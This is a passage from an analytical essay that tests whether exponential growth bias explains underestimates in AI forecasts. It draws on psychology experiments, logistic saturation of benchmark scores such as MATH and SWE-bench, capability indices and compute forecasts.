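| 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.2 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 256 | 46 | 9 | 16 |

After four periods, the quantity is 16 times its starting value. A fully linear thinker expects it to be 5 times the starting value, and Levy and Tasoff's median person expects about 8 times. A person with a θ of 0.5 expects only 4 times, which is less than the linear thinker expects, even though 0.5 sounds like a moderate bias. A person with a θ of 1 expects no growth at all.

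The two formulas therefore describe different mistakes. Although Stango and Zinman define the bias as linearising, their formula always produces an exponential curve, only a slower one. It fits Ben, who assumed a doubling time of seven months instead of four, because his θ would be 3/7, or about 0.43, at every date. A linear thinker's θ would change over time. To produce the straight-line answers in the table, it must be 0.42 after four periods and 0.60 after eight. If researchers fitted the formula to someone's forecasts for several dates, a steady θ would suggest an error about the growth rate, and a rising θ would suggest an error about the shape of the curve.

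Ann's straight line is almost the same as the forecast of someone with an α of 0. She repeated the last increase, so she was already wrong at the first step. Someone with an α of 0 who learns that the quantity grows by 100% per period gets the first step right, because nothing has compounded yet. Three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's subjects were exactly right about a single period, which fits the older formula only if their bias was zero.

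Partial bias is harder to tell apart from Ben's error. Far enough into the future, a person with an α of 0.6 expects a doubling quantity to multiply by about 1.6 in each further period, just as someone who compounds correctly from too low a rate would, so distant forecasts alone can't separate the two. Experiments can separate them by telling people the growth rate. If Ben were told that the time horizon doubles every four months, he would correctly forecast 64 hours in two years, while a biased forecaster's answer would still be too low.

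Levy and Tasoff acknowledge that their measure also depends on what people treat as one period. Suppose a quantity grows sixteenfold in a year. A linear thinker who hears that it doubles every quarter expects it to reach 5 times its present value by the end of the year. Told instead that it grows by 1,500% a year, the same person correctly expects it to reach 16 times its present value. People often state AI's growth as a multiple per year, and a forecaster who thinks in years needs no compounding to predict next year's value. Hypermind's first MATH forecasts closed only nine months before the outcome.

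### What the founding experiments found

Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people short series of numbers and asked them to continue each series by intuition. A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, one value for each of five years. The numbers are rounded powers of e, so each is about 2.72 times the one before, and the correct value five years later is 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that 90% of subjects gave answers less than half the correct value.

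Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, use the 1975 formula to summarise the results. For most subjects, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If m is 1, a β of 0.20 gives a forecast of about 400 for this series, and a β of 0.04 gives about 180, only slightly above the 148 that people had just seen.

The study has become a standard citation, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and presents it as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential dynamics. One problem is that the numbers in the series are rounded. The first two give a growth factor of 7/3, or 2.33, and someone who compounded that factor perfectly would predict about 10,200, less than half of 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria's criterion would count this person among the 90%, even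 though the whole error came from the rounding of those two numbers. Most subjects were probably much further off, given the low values of β, but the example shows how easily a small error in the rate can be mistaken for neglect of compounding.

A forecast of 400 isn't clearly linear either. The series rose by 93 in its last year, and adding 93 for each of the next five years gives 613. Adding the average yearly rise of about 36 gives 329. The typical response lies between these two plausible straight-line forecasts. It also matches compounding by a factor of 1.22 a year, so a single answer can't show which method the subject used.

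Wagenaar and his colleagues believed that subjects compounded growth. When asked to predict one year at a time, subjects multiplied by about the same factor at every step, but the factor was too small. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, call this the most direct evidence that people use "the correct rule but the wrong parameters." On this interpretation, subjects in the best-known experiment on exponential growth bias underestimated the growth rate, whereas popular accounts use the same body of research to argue that people extrapolate linearly.

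Another psychologist, Gregory Jones, disagreed, arguing in *Perception of inflation* (1984) that people continue a series with a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as t² and t³. A polynomial can bend upward like an exponential at first, but it always falls behind eventually. This would be a shape error, though a less extreme one than continuing the series with a straight line.

Wagenaar and Timmers had tested an earlier version of this theory on 128 psychology students in Leiden. Each series ran from 3 to 148 and contained three, five or seven numbers. Fitting the simplest polynomial that passes through all the numbers gives a forecast of 737 from three, 2,625 from five and 4,035 from seven, while the correct answer is about 8,100. If people extrapolate in this way, those who see more numbers should make higher forecasts, but forecasts from seven numbers were only about a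 third as high as those from three. The polynomial theory could explain the results with three numbers, but not those with five or seven.

The researchers attributed this to people judging growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which become smaller when there are more numbers in between. When they fitted their formula, β was close to zero in all three conditions, and only m changed. Widely spaced numbers apparently made subjects expect a large answer without making them more sensitive to the growth rate. If the same applies to people who follow AI, frequent updates on small improvements might lower their forecasts. However, the students had 20 seconds for each problem, while someone who follows a benchmark for years has time to fit a curve.

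Falling series are another way to separate the two errors. Timmers and Wagenaar showed some Utrecht students five yearly values of a shrinking quantity and asked for its value five years later. The steepest of the series that began near 25,000 fell to about 680 by the fifth year, and the correct answer was about 8. The students predicted falling series much better than earlier subjects had predicted rising ones, with a median β between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of them answered correctly. Most of the wrong answers were too high. Extending the series in a straight line would have given answers that were too low, since the quantity in this example fell by about 1,000 in its last year and another fall of that size would take it below zero.

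Levy and Tasoff found the opposite error. Their formula implies that a biased person overestimates how much a shrinking asset will lose, and their subjects made this kind of mistake. An asset that loses 20% of its value a year for four years keeps 41% of it, but someone who subtracts 20% of the original value each year expects it to keep only 20%. The results may differ because Levy and Tasoff stated growth rates, which people can simply add up, while Timmers and Wagenaar showed students past values and left them to estimate the rate.

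AI forecasting is more like the second task, because a forecaster usually sees past scores or a chart and has to infer a growth rate before compounding it. The experiments closest to this situation provide the weakest support for the theory that people simply extrapolate in a straight line.

### Charts and epidemics

The Covid-19 pandemic prompted new experiments on people who had a practical reason to understand exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues asked people in the United States to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. Some participants allowed for acceleration, but the average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. These estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and participants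 understated growth by 45.7% on average.

This is clearer evidence of a shape error than the founding experiment provides, because the researchers could see the path of the estimates as well as their endpoint. But it isn't evidence about forecasts, because participants were estimating what had already happened. People who remembered one or two case counts from the news might also have filled in the rest with a straight line to save effort.

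Charts bring the task closer to forecasting. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each judged 20 figures of an epidemic's growth under a time limit. They underestimated growth most when the vertical axis was linear and the epidemic was at a more advanced stage. With a logarithmic axis, their predictions were close to the correct values. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so a person can project it correctly by extending the line by eye, without doing any calculation.

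Logarithmic charts can also cause errors in the opposite direction. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people underestimated growth on a linear axis and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. People often misread the small marks between labelled values on the logarithmic axis because they assumed the marks were evenly spaced in value. The linear chart was easier to read, with about 90% correct answers to the first three questions, but about 40% of participants were wrong when they had to compare curves and predict future growth.

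These experiments suggest that people who rely on METR's logarithmic chart of time horizons would show little of the usual bias and might even overestimate growth. Charts of benchmark scores usually have an ordinary percentage axis, which doesn't help readers see compounding in whatever drives the scores.

How the growth rate is stated may also matter. A person given a doubling time can count steps, so six doublings become 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, while a person given a percentage has to compound it. Forecasters of the time horizon usually see its growth stated as a doubling time.

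### Education, money and spreadsheets

Students who had 20 or 30 seconds to answer and were told to avoid formal mathematics are poor stand-ins for AI forecasters. Hypermind's contestants could work on their answers for weeks, the XPT's participants debated theirs for four months, and both groups could win money for accuracy. The bias explains their forecasts only if it persists when people have much more time and a financial reason to be accurate.

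Levy and Tasoff provide some of the best evidence that exponential growth bias can persist even when people have tools and a reason to be accurate. They paid people according to the accuracy of their answers to questions about the value of financial assets. Subjects took part online and could use a financial calculator or ask a friend for help. About a third still ignored compounding completely, and 96% underestimated it at least somewhat. Neither age nor education predicted the size of the bias, and showing people a graph did not reduce their errors.

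The result also matters for crowd forecasts, because averaging cancels out errors in different directions but not an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. If a crowd had the same spread of bias as Levy and Tasoff's sample, its median forecast for a quantity that doubled four times would be about half the correct value.

Actual forecasting crowds may well be less biased. General education is a weak substitute for practice with growth curves, and people who know more mathematics make smaller errors when they extrapolate noisy exponential graphs. Levy and Tasoff also caution that considerable measurement error in their estimates of α makes any link with education harder to detect. Their subjects also had less reason to be careful than professional forecasters, who risk their reputations as well as a prize.

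People who have a calculator may not use it, or may use it incorrectly. In a later laboratory study, Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, with or without a spreadsheet. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that the amount people would pay for help with arithmetic bore little relation to how much the help would benefit them.

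Cordes and colleagues also separate arithmetic problems from conceptual ones. Someone with an arithmetic problem knows that 2 must be multiplied by itself ten times but can't do it mentally, and a calculator solves that. A calculator doesn't help someone with a conceptual problem, who multiplies 2 by ten instead. Most AI forecasters presumably know how compound growth works, so conceptual problems are probably rarer among them. But they could still make an intuitive estimate and never check it, particularly on a platform where they answer dozens of questions.

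In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Lammers and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by taking people through the calculation one step at a time. This may explain why a graph didn't help Levy and Tasoff's subjects, since a graph shows that growth is fast but not how to calculate it. A forecasting team can give its members similar instruction, because one person can work out the implied number and post it for everyone else. That gives the XPT's superforecasters an advantage over people who answer alone, but only if they start from the right growth rate.

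These findings make it plausible that AI forecasters have this bias, but they don't show how large it is. The bias persists in the general population despite payment, education and access to tools, but it shrinks with mathematical knowledge, step-by-step calculation and, in some tasks, logarithmic charts. People who forecast AI for prizes are likely to have more of these aids than most people.

### From the laboratory to a forecast

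The argument that exponential growth bias caused a low AI forecast needs four premises:

1. The quantity was growing exponentially over the forecast period.
2. Forecasters had a usable estimate of its growth rate.
3. They projected less growth than that rate implied.
4. They did so because they misperceived compounding, rather than because they had reasons to expect a slowdown.

Evidence for exponential growth has to cover the forecast period as well as the years before it. On a logarithmic axis, the values should continue along roughly the same straight line after the forecast closed. This is a reasonable test for compute or the time horizon. Benchmark scores have a ceiling of 100%, so they can grow exponentially over at most part of their range.

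Whether forecasters had a usable growth rate depends on the data available on the day they answered. They had no such rate for MATH in 2022, because the record score had barely moved before Minerva and there was almost no past growth to compound. Hypermind's contestants might have compounded growth in something else, such as compute, but they would then have needed a way to convert it into a MATH score.

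The third premise concerns the gap between the forecast and what the known rate implied, which can differ greatly from the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a quantity had been doubling every seven months, a forecaster extended that trend correctly, and growth then accelerated to a doubling every four months. After two years the forecast would be too low by a factor of about six, even though it matched what the known rate implied. The simplest way to check for the first gap is to ask each person for both a growth rate and a future value. If someone says a quantity doubles every six months and will be five times as high in two years, the two answers conflict unless the person expects growth to slow.

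That exception makes the fourth premise difficult. Consider a forecaster who knows that four doublings would multiply a quantity by 16 but thinks growth is equally likely to stop after two, three or four of them. The quantity would then grow by a factor of 4, 8 or 16, so the forecaster's median is 8. Levy and Tasoff's median subject, who partly ignores compounding, would give 8.2 for four doublings. The two answers are almost the same, but the subject has miscalculated, while the forecaster has judged that growth may stop early, which might be reasonable if money or data were running short.

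Written reasons can help show whether forecasters overlooked compounding or expected a slowdown, and the XPT collected many of them because it gave prizes for useful arguments. But people can invent a reason after making an intuitive guess, so a follow-up question would be more informative. After someone has given both a growth rate and a forecast, a researcher could show them the value their rate implies. Someone who had overlooked compounding should then raise the forecast, while someone who expected a slowdown should keep it and explain why. This test is imperfect because some people will change their answer simply because an authority has shown them a different number.

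A low forecast may also come from trend damping, a general tendency to expect less change than a trend implies. People do this with straight-line trends too, which have no compounding to misperceive.

### The pattern the bias should leave

The formulas predict a pattern in forecasters' errors, even when their reasoning is unknown. The table shows how far a fully linear forecaster who knows the true growth rate would fall short, as a percentage of the actual value.

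| Periods ahead | 10% growth per period | 50% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| 4 | 4% | 41% | 69% |
| 8 | 16% | 80% | 96% |

The shortfall grows with the forecast horizon and the growth rate. When a quantity grows by 10% per period, the bias hardly affects a forecast two periods ahead, so a large error there needs another explanation. If the quantity doubles each period instead, the bias should make forecasts a few periods ahead much too low. These shortfalls assume that forecasters neglect compounding completely, and partial neglect would make them smaller.

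Ben's forecasts also get steadily worse as the horizon grows, so a growing error is not enough to identify the bias. The pattern across years is more informative, since equal yearly increases point to Ann's error and equal yearly ratios to Ben's. Researchers need forecasts from the same person for at least three dates to see this pattern, though the current value can count as the first. A group's median can mislead, because the people who give the median answer for one year may differ from those who give it for the next.

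Someone who knows the growth rate should also make almost no error when forecasting a single period ahead. A large error in a one-period forecast is therefore evidence against simple neglect of compounding, unless the forecaster thinks in shorter periods or, like Ann, uses the last increase to predict the next.

Someone who ignores compounding should underestimate every quantity that grows exponentially, including computer hardware as well as AI test scores. At the pace implied by Suleyman's figures, the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every five months. Over two years that is nearly a 28-fold increase, but someone who added the starting amount every five months, instead of doubling, would expect less than a sixfold one. Compute forecasts should therefore be far too low, but the Metaculus tournament's were too high overall. Forecasters with the bias could still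 make forecasts that are too high if they assumed too fast a growth rate, but anyone who blames the bias for the benchmark forecasts would then have to explain why the two errors combined differently for compute and for benchmarks.

Quantities that shrink by a constant percentage would provide a further check, because linear extrapolation and underestimating the rate of change lead to opposite errors in predicting them. If the price of a given amount of computation falls by 20% a year, someone who extrapolates linearly will predict a price that is too low, while someone who underestimates the rate of decline will predict one that is too high. A forecaster who expects too little progress on everything would make only the second error. Timmers and Wagenaar's results with falling series suggest that people are quite likely to make the second error when they work from past values.

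The most direct test would be an experiment on the forecasters themselves. Researchers could give participants questions like Levy and Tasoff's, with stated growth rates and prizes for accuracy, then ask them to forecast compute, time horizons and benchmark scores. If the bias matters, people with a lower α should make lower forecasts of exponentially growing quantities, even after the researchers account for general numeracy and expectations of a slowdown. The researchers could also randomly assign participants to see past AI progress on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Higher forecasts from the logarithmic group would show that the chart affects judgement, though the experiments with epidemic charts suggest checking whether that group had become more accurate or had started to overestimate.

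The laboratory studies described here tested people on savings, number series and epidemics, so they support the claim about AI only by analogy. Applying their results to AI forecasters assumes that people judge AI trends the way they judge those quantities, and that enough of the bias remains to affect forecasts despite practice, prizes and better charts.

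## Test scores have a ceiling, so their curves are S-shaped

Savings and epidemics can double many times before they reach a limit, but a percentage score can double only a few times. A system that solves 5% of a benchmark can double its score four times, to 80%, but not a fifth time, because the maximum is 100%. A system at 60% can't double its score at all. A benchmark score can therefore grow exponentially only while it is low, so neglect of compounding could make a forecast too low only at that stage.

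### Why steady progress gives an S-shaped curve

An AI system's test scores can follow an S-shaped curve even if its ability rises by the same amount every year. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system takes a 100-question test and solves every question below its ability level and fails the rest. Most tests have a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between, so its score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If it starts with 5 correct answers, it might add 8, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 in successive years, for scores of 5, 13, 28, 51, 74, 89 and 96.

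These numbers come from a logistic curve, whose formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, C is the system's ability, D is the difficulty of the middle question, and k is larger when the questions are more alike in difficulty. The score is 50% when C equals D. The formula is exact if the difficulties follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and other bell-shaped distributions give similar curves.

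Log-odds turn this curve into a straight line. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(C − D)

If ability rises by a constant amount each year, so do the log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 95% has 2.94. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

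When the log-odds of a score p rise by r a year, the score rises at a yearly rate of r × p × (1 − p). When the score is low, 1 − p is close to 1, so the rate is nearly proportional to the score and growth is nearly exponential. The score rises fastest at 50%. Near the top, the share of unsolved questions shrinks by a nearly constant percentage each year.

### Where a straight line goes wrong

The table shows a score that starts at 5% and gains 1 in log-odds each year. The straight line keeps adding 4.75 points a year, the score's initial speed. The exponential keeps the initial growth rate of 95% a year, compounded continuously. The last column is a logistic curve that gains 0.5 in log-odds each year, half the true rate.

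| Year | Actual score | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 13% | 8% |
| 2 | 28% | 15% | 33% | 13% |
| 3 | 51% | 19% | 86% | 19% |
| 4 | 74% | 24% | 224% | 28% |
| 5 | 89% | 29% | 578% | 39% |

After three years the score is 51%. The straight line gives 19%, the kind of underestimate that people blame on exponential growth bias. But the exponential gives 86%, so a forecaster who compounds perfectly but forgets the ceiling overestimates the score by a slightly larger margin.

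The half-rate logistic also gives 19% in year 3. The forecaster who uses it has made only a rate error, while the forecaster who uses the straight line knows the true starting speed and has made only a shape error. As with Ann and Ben, we can tell the two apart only by their forecasts for other years.

From a starting score of 60%, the same yearly gain in log-odds raises the score to 80% after one year and 92% after two. The straight line now rises by 24 points a year, giving 84% and then 108%, so someone who extends the current trend expects too much progress. From 30%, the straight line gives 51%, 72% and 93% over three years, while the actual scores are 54%, 76% and 90%, so the linear forecast is off by only 3 or 4 points each year.

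Exponential growth bias can therefore cause underestimates only when the starting score is low and the forecast is long enough for the curve to bend upward. It could affect a three-year forecast for a benchmark at 5%, but not for one at 60%.

Real scores follow this pattern only roughly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted logistic curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The paper also tried a cruder shape, in which a score stays at 0% until a model is good enough, then rises in a straight line to 100%. This shape fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic. If the cruder shape is right, the questions on a typical test are spread evenly over a range of difficulty, and once a score starts to rise, a straight line is the correct forecast until it reaches the top. The exponential stage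 at the bottom therefore depends partly on an assumption about how tests are built.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so the curve starts there instead of at zero. Errors in a benchmark's questions or answer key can lower the ceiling below 100%.

### The MATH forecasts in log-odds

The MATH score was 6.9% in 2021, low enough for compounding to matter. Hypermind's forecasts for four different years show the shape of the curve forecasters expected.

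| Date | Forecast | Log-odds of forecast | First step continued in a straight line | Log-odds rising 0.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 6.9% (actual) | −2.60 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 12.7% | 12% |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 19% | 22% |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | 26% | 36% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | 33% | 53% |

The forecasts bend upward and end far above the straight line. The line's 2025 value shifts by about a point depending on the date assumed for the first score. In log-odds, the forecasts rise by 2.7 in just under four years, or about 0.7 a year. The steps are 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88, and the first covers only ten or eleven months, so the rise is uneven but doesn't fade. Steinhardt noticed the acceleration at the time and found the forecasts surprisingly bold.

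The evidence for the bend comes mostly from the last forecast year, because the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 are only two and five points above the straight line. An exponential that doubles every 16 months gives 11%, 18%, 31% and 52%, which fits the forecasts about as well as the logistic curve does. Because the forecasts stay near or below 50%, we can't tell from them whether the forecasters had a ceiling in mind, but a crowd that simply extended straight lines would not have produced them.

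Each year's figure is a separate judgment, so the path may not match what any single forecaster believed. But at least some forecasters must have expected acceleration, unless different people answered for different years. If the same people had answered every question and each had drawn a straight line from 6.9%, the forecaster with the middle slope would have given the middle answer every year, and the group's path would have been straight too.

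The crowd badly underestimated the speed of progress. By June 2022 the actual score had risen by 2.6 in log-odds, almost four times the 0.67 that the forecast implied. Nearly all of that rise came from Minerva. Over the following year the score rose by 0.8, to 69.6%, close to the pace the original forecasters had assumed. Progress then sped up again, with a further rise of 2.1 in the eighteen months to the start of 2025, when Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%. Over the whole period the score gained about 1.6 a year, more than twice the forecast rate, and almost half the total gain came before July 2022.

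The last of these figures is sensitive to small errors in the test because log-odds magnify differences near 100%. If 2% of the problems had wrong answer keys and the true ceiling were 98%, the final score would be 3.4 in log-odds instead of 2.9. The rules of a test can matter as much. A reader of *AI forecasting two years in* pointed out that a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3% on MATH shortly after the 2023 forecasts resolved. Another reader replied that the rules excluded calculators. The gap between 69.6% and 84.3% is 0.85 in log-odds, about as much as the record had risen over the previous year.

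A mistake about the curve's shape could not have caused the whole 2022 miss. At the forecasters' own pace of 0.7 a year, the choice between a straight line and a curve changes the June 2022 forecast by only about one percentage point. The choice matters much more at the true pace, where a straight line with the correct starting speed gives 24% and the actual result was 50.3%. But the forecasters predicted 12.7%, about half of that straight-line forecast, so they must have assumed too low a rate, whatever curve they had in mind.

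### Saturation as an explanation

An S-shaped curve can explain why benchmark scores surprise people on the way up, as well as why they level off. A score stays near zero for years, forecasters get used to small gains, and then it starts rising quickly. If this is right, forecasts should be too low when made at the bottom of the curve and too high when made near the top.

At the bottom of the S-curve, this explanation and exponential growth bias describe almost the same mistake, since in both cases someone extends a straight line while the real curve bends upward above it. Above 50%, someone who extends the steep part of the curve will forecast too high, an error that exponential growth bias doesn't explain.

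Scores near zero also contain little information. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds most to changes in ability close to its own difficulty, and notes that a steep curve makes it respond over only a narrow range. Below that range, a model can improve a great deal while its score hardly moves. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem with the newest benchmarks in their data, where almost all the scores lay on the flat part of the curve. They suspect that their method made those benchmarks look harder than they are. A forecaster with the right formula can make the same error, because a score of 2% could belong to a test that models will master next year or to one that will take them five years.

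The next table is an attempt to separate errors about the curve's shape from errors about the rate of progress on four benchmarks. It assumes that the log-odds of the score rose steadily from the starting score to the actual result. A straight line from the starting score, with the same initial slope as that curve, then shows what someone would have forecast if they knew how fast progress would be but ignored the curve.

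| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Straight line at the true starting speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 24% | 50.3% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 63% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 82% | 80.9% |

The two 2025 forecasts that were too low started in the lower half of the scale, and the one that was too high started well above the middle. Saturation predicts this order, although three benchmarks from one survey are limited evidence. The sizes of the misses fit less well. On OSWorld, whose tasks changed during the year, a straight line comes within three points of the median forecast, so an error about the curve's shape could explain most of the miss. On Cybench, a shape error can't explain any of the miss, because a straight line at the true speed would have been slightly too high. The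 respondents underestimated the speed, expecting a rise of 1.1 in log-odds when the actual rise was 2.1.

Epoch AI reports that some respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to saturate quickly because scores had reached the steep part of the S-shaped curve, and they gave forecasts close to 90%. But at 71.7%, scores were already past the steepest part. Reaching 88% would have taken a rise of about 1.1 in log-odds, and the actual rise was 0.5. These respondents assumed a reasonable curve but too high a rate, which is the reverse of the MATH error.

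A forecast of 88% would be even bolder if flawed problems lowered the ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. If the highest possible score was 90%, a system would have to solve 98% of the sound problems to score 88%. Epoch AI's analyst doubted that flawed problems had held the score down to 80.9% and thought that chance might have played a part. If more than 10% of the problems are flawed, the ceiling is lower and explains more of the overshoot.

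Saturation explains the Metaculus tournament results less well. The crowd's forecast for PASCAL-Context was too low, even though scores were already above the midpoint, where extending a straight line should lead to overestimates. As saturation predicts, the crowd did overestimate scores on WikiSQL and SQuAD 2.0, which were around 90%.

Log-odds also change which of these errors is larger. The crowd was 5.3 points too low on PASCAL-Context and 3.8 points too high on WikiSQL. In log-odds, the WikiSQL error is larger, at 0.42 compared with 0.24, because one point near the ceiling represents more progress than one point in the middle. Measuring errors in points therefore makes overestimates near the ceiling look smaller than they are.

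Adding up percentage points is safe in the middle of the scale. Steinhardt forecast the 2023 MATH score partly by adding the points he expected from separate improvements to the existing 50.3%. The record then rose by 19 points. The same gain in log-odds would have added only about 7 points to the 2021 score of 6.9%, and about 5 to a score of 90%. Adding up points worked tolerably in 2022 partly because the MATH record happened to be near 50%.

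### Combined capability indices

A single benchmark can't show whether AI ability is rising steadily, since scores near 0% or 100% are uninformative. Researchers have therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, according to Epoch AI. If one student scores 70% on an easy exam and another scores 60% on a hard one, testers can compare them using the scores of a third student who took both.

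Ho and colleagues apply this to AI with the logistic formula given above. They assign each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The procedure uses no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

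The best models' ability rose roughly in a straight line from 2023, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When the researchers dropped some of the benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis a hundred times, the median slope was 0.54. Scores on individual benchmarks jumped and flattened throughout this period.

The line is not perfectly straight. When the researchers searched for a single break, they found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. That 1.95-fold increase is just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. Their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this break would be weak evidence on its own.

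Later analyses also found acceleration. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, again starting in April 2024. The index is the same measure rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve predict data later than the data they were fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Across those three, a pair of straight lines did best, with one line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On any one of the measures, several upward-bending curves also did well. The three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically.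 The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a slope of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The thirteen reasoning models that set a new record on release all lie within about two points of the trend line. Recent progress on this scale looks linear and fast.

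If the slope changes, even a forecaster who uses the right scale will get the rate wrong. Ho and colleagues tested this by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low over the following year. The date was unfavorable because it came just before reasoning models arrived, but most people who forecast 2025 benchmarks from earlier trends were in a similar position. If ability grows twice as fast, the yearly gain in log-odds doubles on every benchmark. In the worked example above, the score after three years would then be 51% instead of 19%.

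The indices reduce all of a model's skills to one number. That number predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. A forecast for one benchmark can therefore be wrong even when the forecast for general ability is right.

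### Progress is exponential on some scales only

The same series of test results can be linear, S-shaped or exponential, depending on the unit. In the worked example, the log-odds rise in a straight line, the percentage of correct answers follows an S-shape, and the odds of a correct answer multiply by 2.72 every year.

Ability indices raise the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that a model's index value predicts its time horizon well if one takes the logarithm of the horizon, and they fitted the formula

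time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A constant yearly gain in C therefore multiplies the time horizon by the same factor each year. Under the formula, the 1.05-unit gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 makes the horizon about 48 times as long. Percentage differences between index scores are meaningless because the zero points are arbitrary. For example, GPT-5 scores 66% higher than GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale but 19% higher on Epoch AI's.

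*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the straight index chart and the steeply rising time-horizon chart "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". It argues that exponential growth is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero. For example, 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the Celsius zero is a convention. Even comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale, which AI measures don't guarantee. The essay notes that if time horizon were proportional to ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it.

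This objection also applies to the index. Its units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow logistic curves that differ only in position and steepness. Under that assumption, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a move from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a move from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. According to the essay, this hardly changes the overall picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. The essay presents the choice of tests as a bigger concern. Designers aim new benchmarks at tasks that current models do poorly on, which changes the range of difficulty the tests cover. The 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizon might therefore be partly an artefact of measurement.

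Dropping benchmarks at random, as Ho and colleagues did, doesn't answer that worry, because every benchmark they kept had gone through the same process. But the objection applies to claims about ability in general and barely weakens forecasts of a stated quantity. A forecaster predicting a MATH score needs to know how the score will change, however well it measures mathematical ability.

Compute or task length can grow exponentially while scores on a half-solved benchmark are about to slow down. Exponential AI progress therefore doesn't imply that forecasters should have expected exponential growth in scores, an inference that advocates of exponential growth bias often make. Forecasters can also predict exponential growth without compounding anything. Epoch AI notes that, when it launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Someone who extends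 the index in a straight line at 14 points a year, and trusts that conversion, will predict that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

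## Forecasts of compute, revenue and task length

Unlike benchmark scores, spending, revenue and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete have no maximum, so each can keep doubling as long as money, chips and research allow. If exponential growth bias lowers AI forecasts in general, nearly all forecasts of these quantities should be too low, with the largest underestimates for the fastest growth and the most distant dates.

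### Computing power and the cost of training

In the Metaculus tournament, the crowd's forecasts on compute questions were too high overall. These questions covered the total capacity of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and how much computation a dollar buys on the best graphics chips. Some of these forecasts were among the largest errors in the tournament. Open Philanthropy's reviewer also found that, across all topics, when the crowd's forecast was too high, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles.

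A straight line through past values overestimates a growing quantity only if the yearly gains start to shrink. These forecasters more likely assumed too high a growth rate, perhaps one from a period when hardware was improving faster. The reviewer doubted that TOP500 capacity is relevant to AI, because these machines mostly run numerical simulations and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Forecasts of TOP500 capacity are still a fair test of whether people underestimate compounding growth.

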